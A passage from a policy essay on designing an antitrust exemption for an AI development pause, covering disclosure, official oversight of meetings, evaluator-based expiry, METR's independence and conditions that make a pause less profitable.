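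Private suits also tend to catch companies that speak openly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the subscribers built their complaint from the companies' own public statements. A cautious lawyer would advise executives to say less next time, so customers could not rely on voluntary openness, and the exemption itself would have to require publication.

Publishing an agreement in full would conflict with the need to keep secret any weaknesses that attackers could use. An exemption could require the companies to publish who had agreed, what they had stopped doing and when the agreement would end, which would give customers enough information to sue. The companies would give the technical reasons for the pause only to officials and the relevant committees of Congress.

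Requiring an official to be present is harder to reconcile with the need for speed. An engineer who finds a dangerous flaw at midnight should not have to wait for an official before warning a rival. A law could allow urgent technical warnings at any time, if the companies kept a record and sent it to the authority within a day or two, and still require an official at any meeting about stopping work. The CATS Act already covers such warnings, but it does not require companies to report them and sets no requirements for meetings.

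An early expiry date limits the harm to consumers but, like any fixed end date, weakens the threat of retaliation against firms that break the agreement. A pause could instead end after any 90-day period unless an independent evaluator confirmed that the danger remained. This would make the end less predictable, and the agreement could not continue merely because nobody objected.

This arrangement gives the evaluator a great deal of power, so its independence matters. Critics have questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator that Amodei suggested. The American Conservative notes that METR received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative offers no evidence that METR has favoured Anthropic, but an evaluator that could halt a rival's work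 would have to be free even of apparent ties. The Commerce Department's AI centre could do the testing itself, or the department could assign evaluators to developers at random and pay the evaluators from a fee on the whole industry.

Singh suggests conditions that the Justice Department could attach to a review letter for Glasswing, and most of them would suit a pause. Members could use what they learned only for security. The department would check that the security reasons justified limiting access, and that the group's best practices did not become a standard newcomers could not meet.

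An authority could also make a pause less profitable. It could require each signatory to spend its training savings on safety research, which would remove the $3 billion that made a dishonest pause attractive in the example above. It could forbid price rises on existing models during the pause. The authority would have to impose this limit, because the companies could not safely agree on it themselves. In *Maricopa*, the Supreme Court treated an agreement on maximum fees as price fixing. Officials would need to audit the safety spending, because accountants can disguise ordinary research as safety research. Accepting these conditions would still be better evidence of a developer's motives than any public statement.
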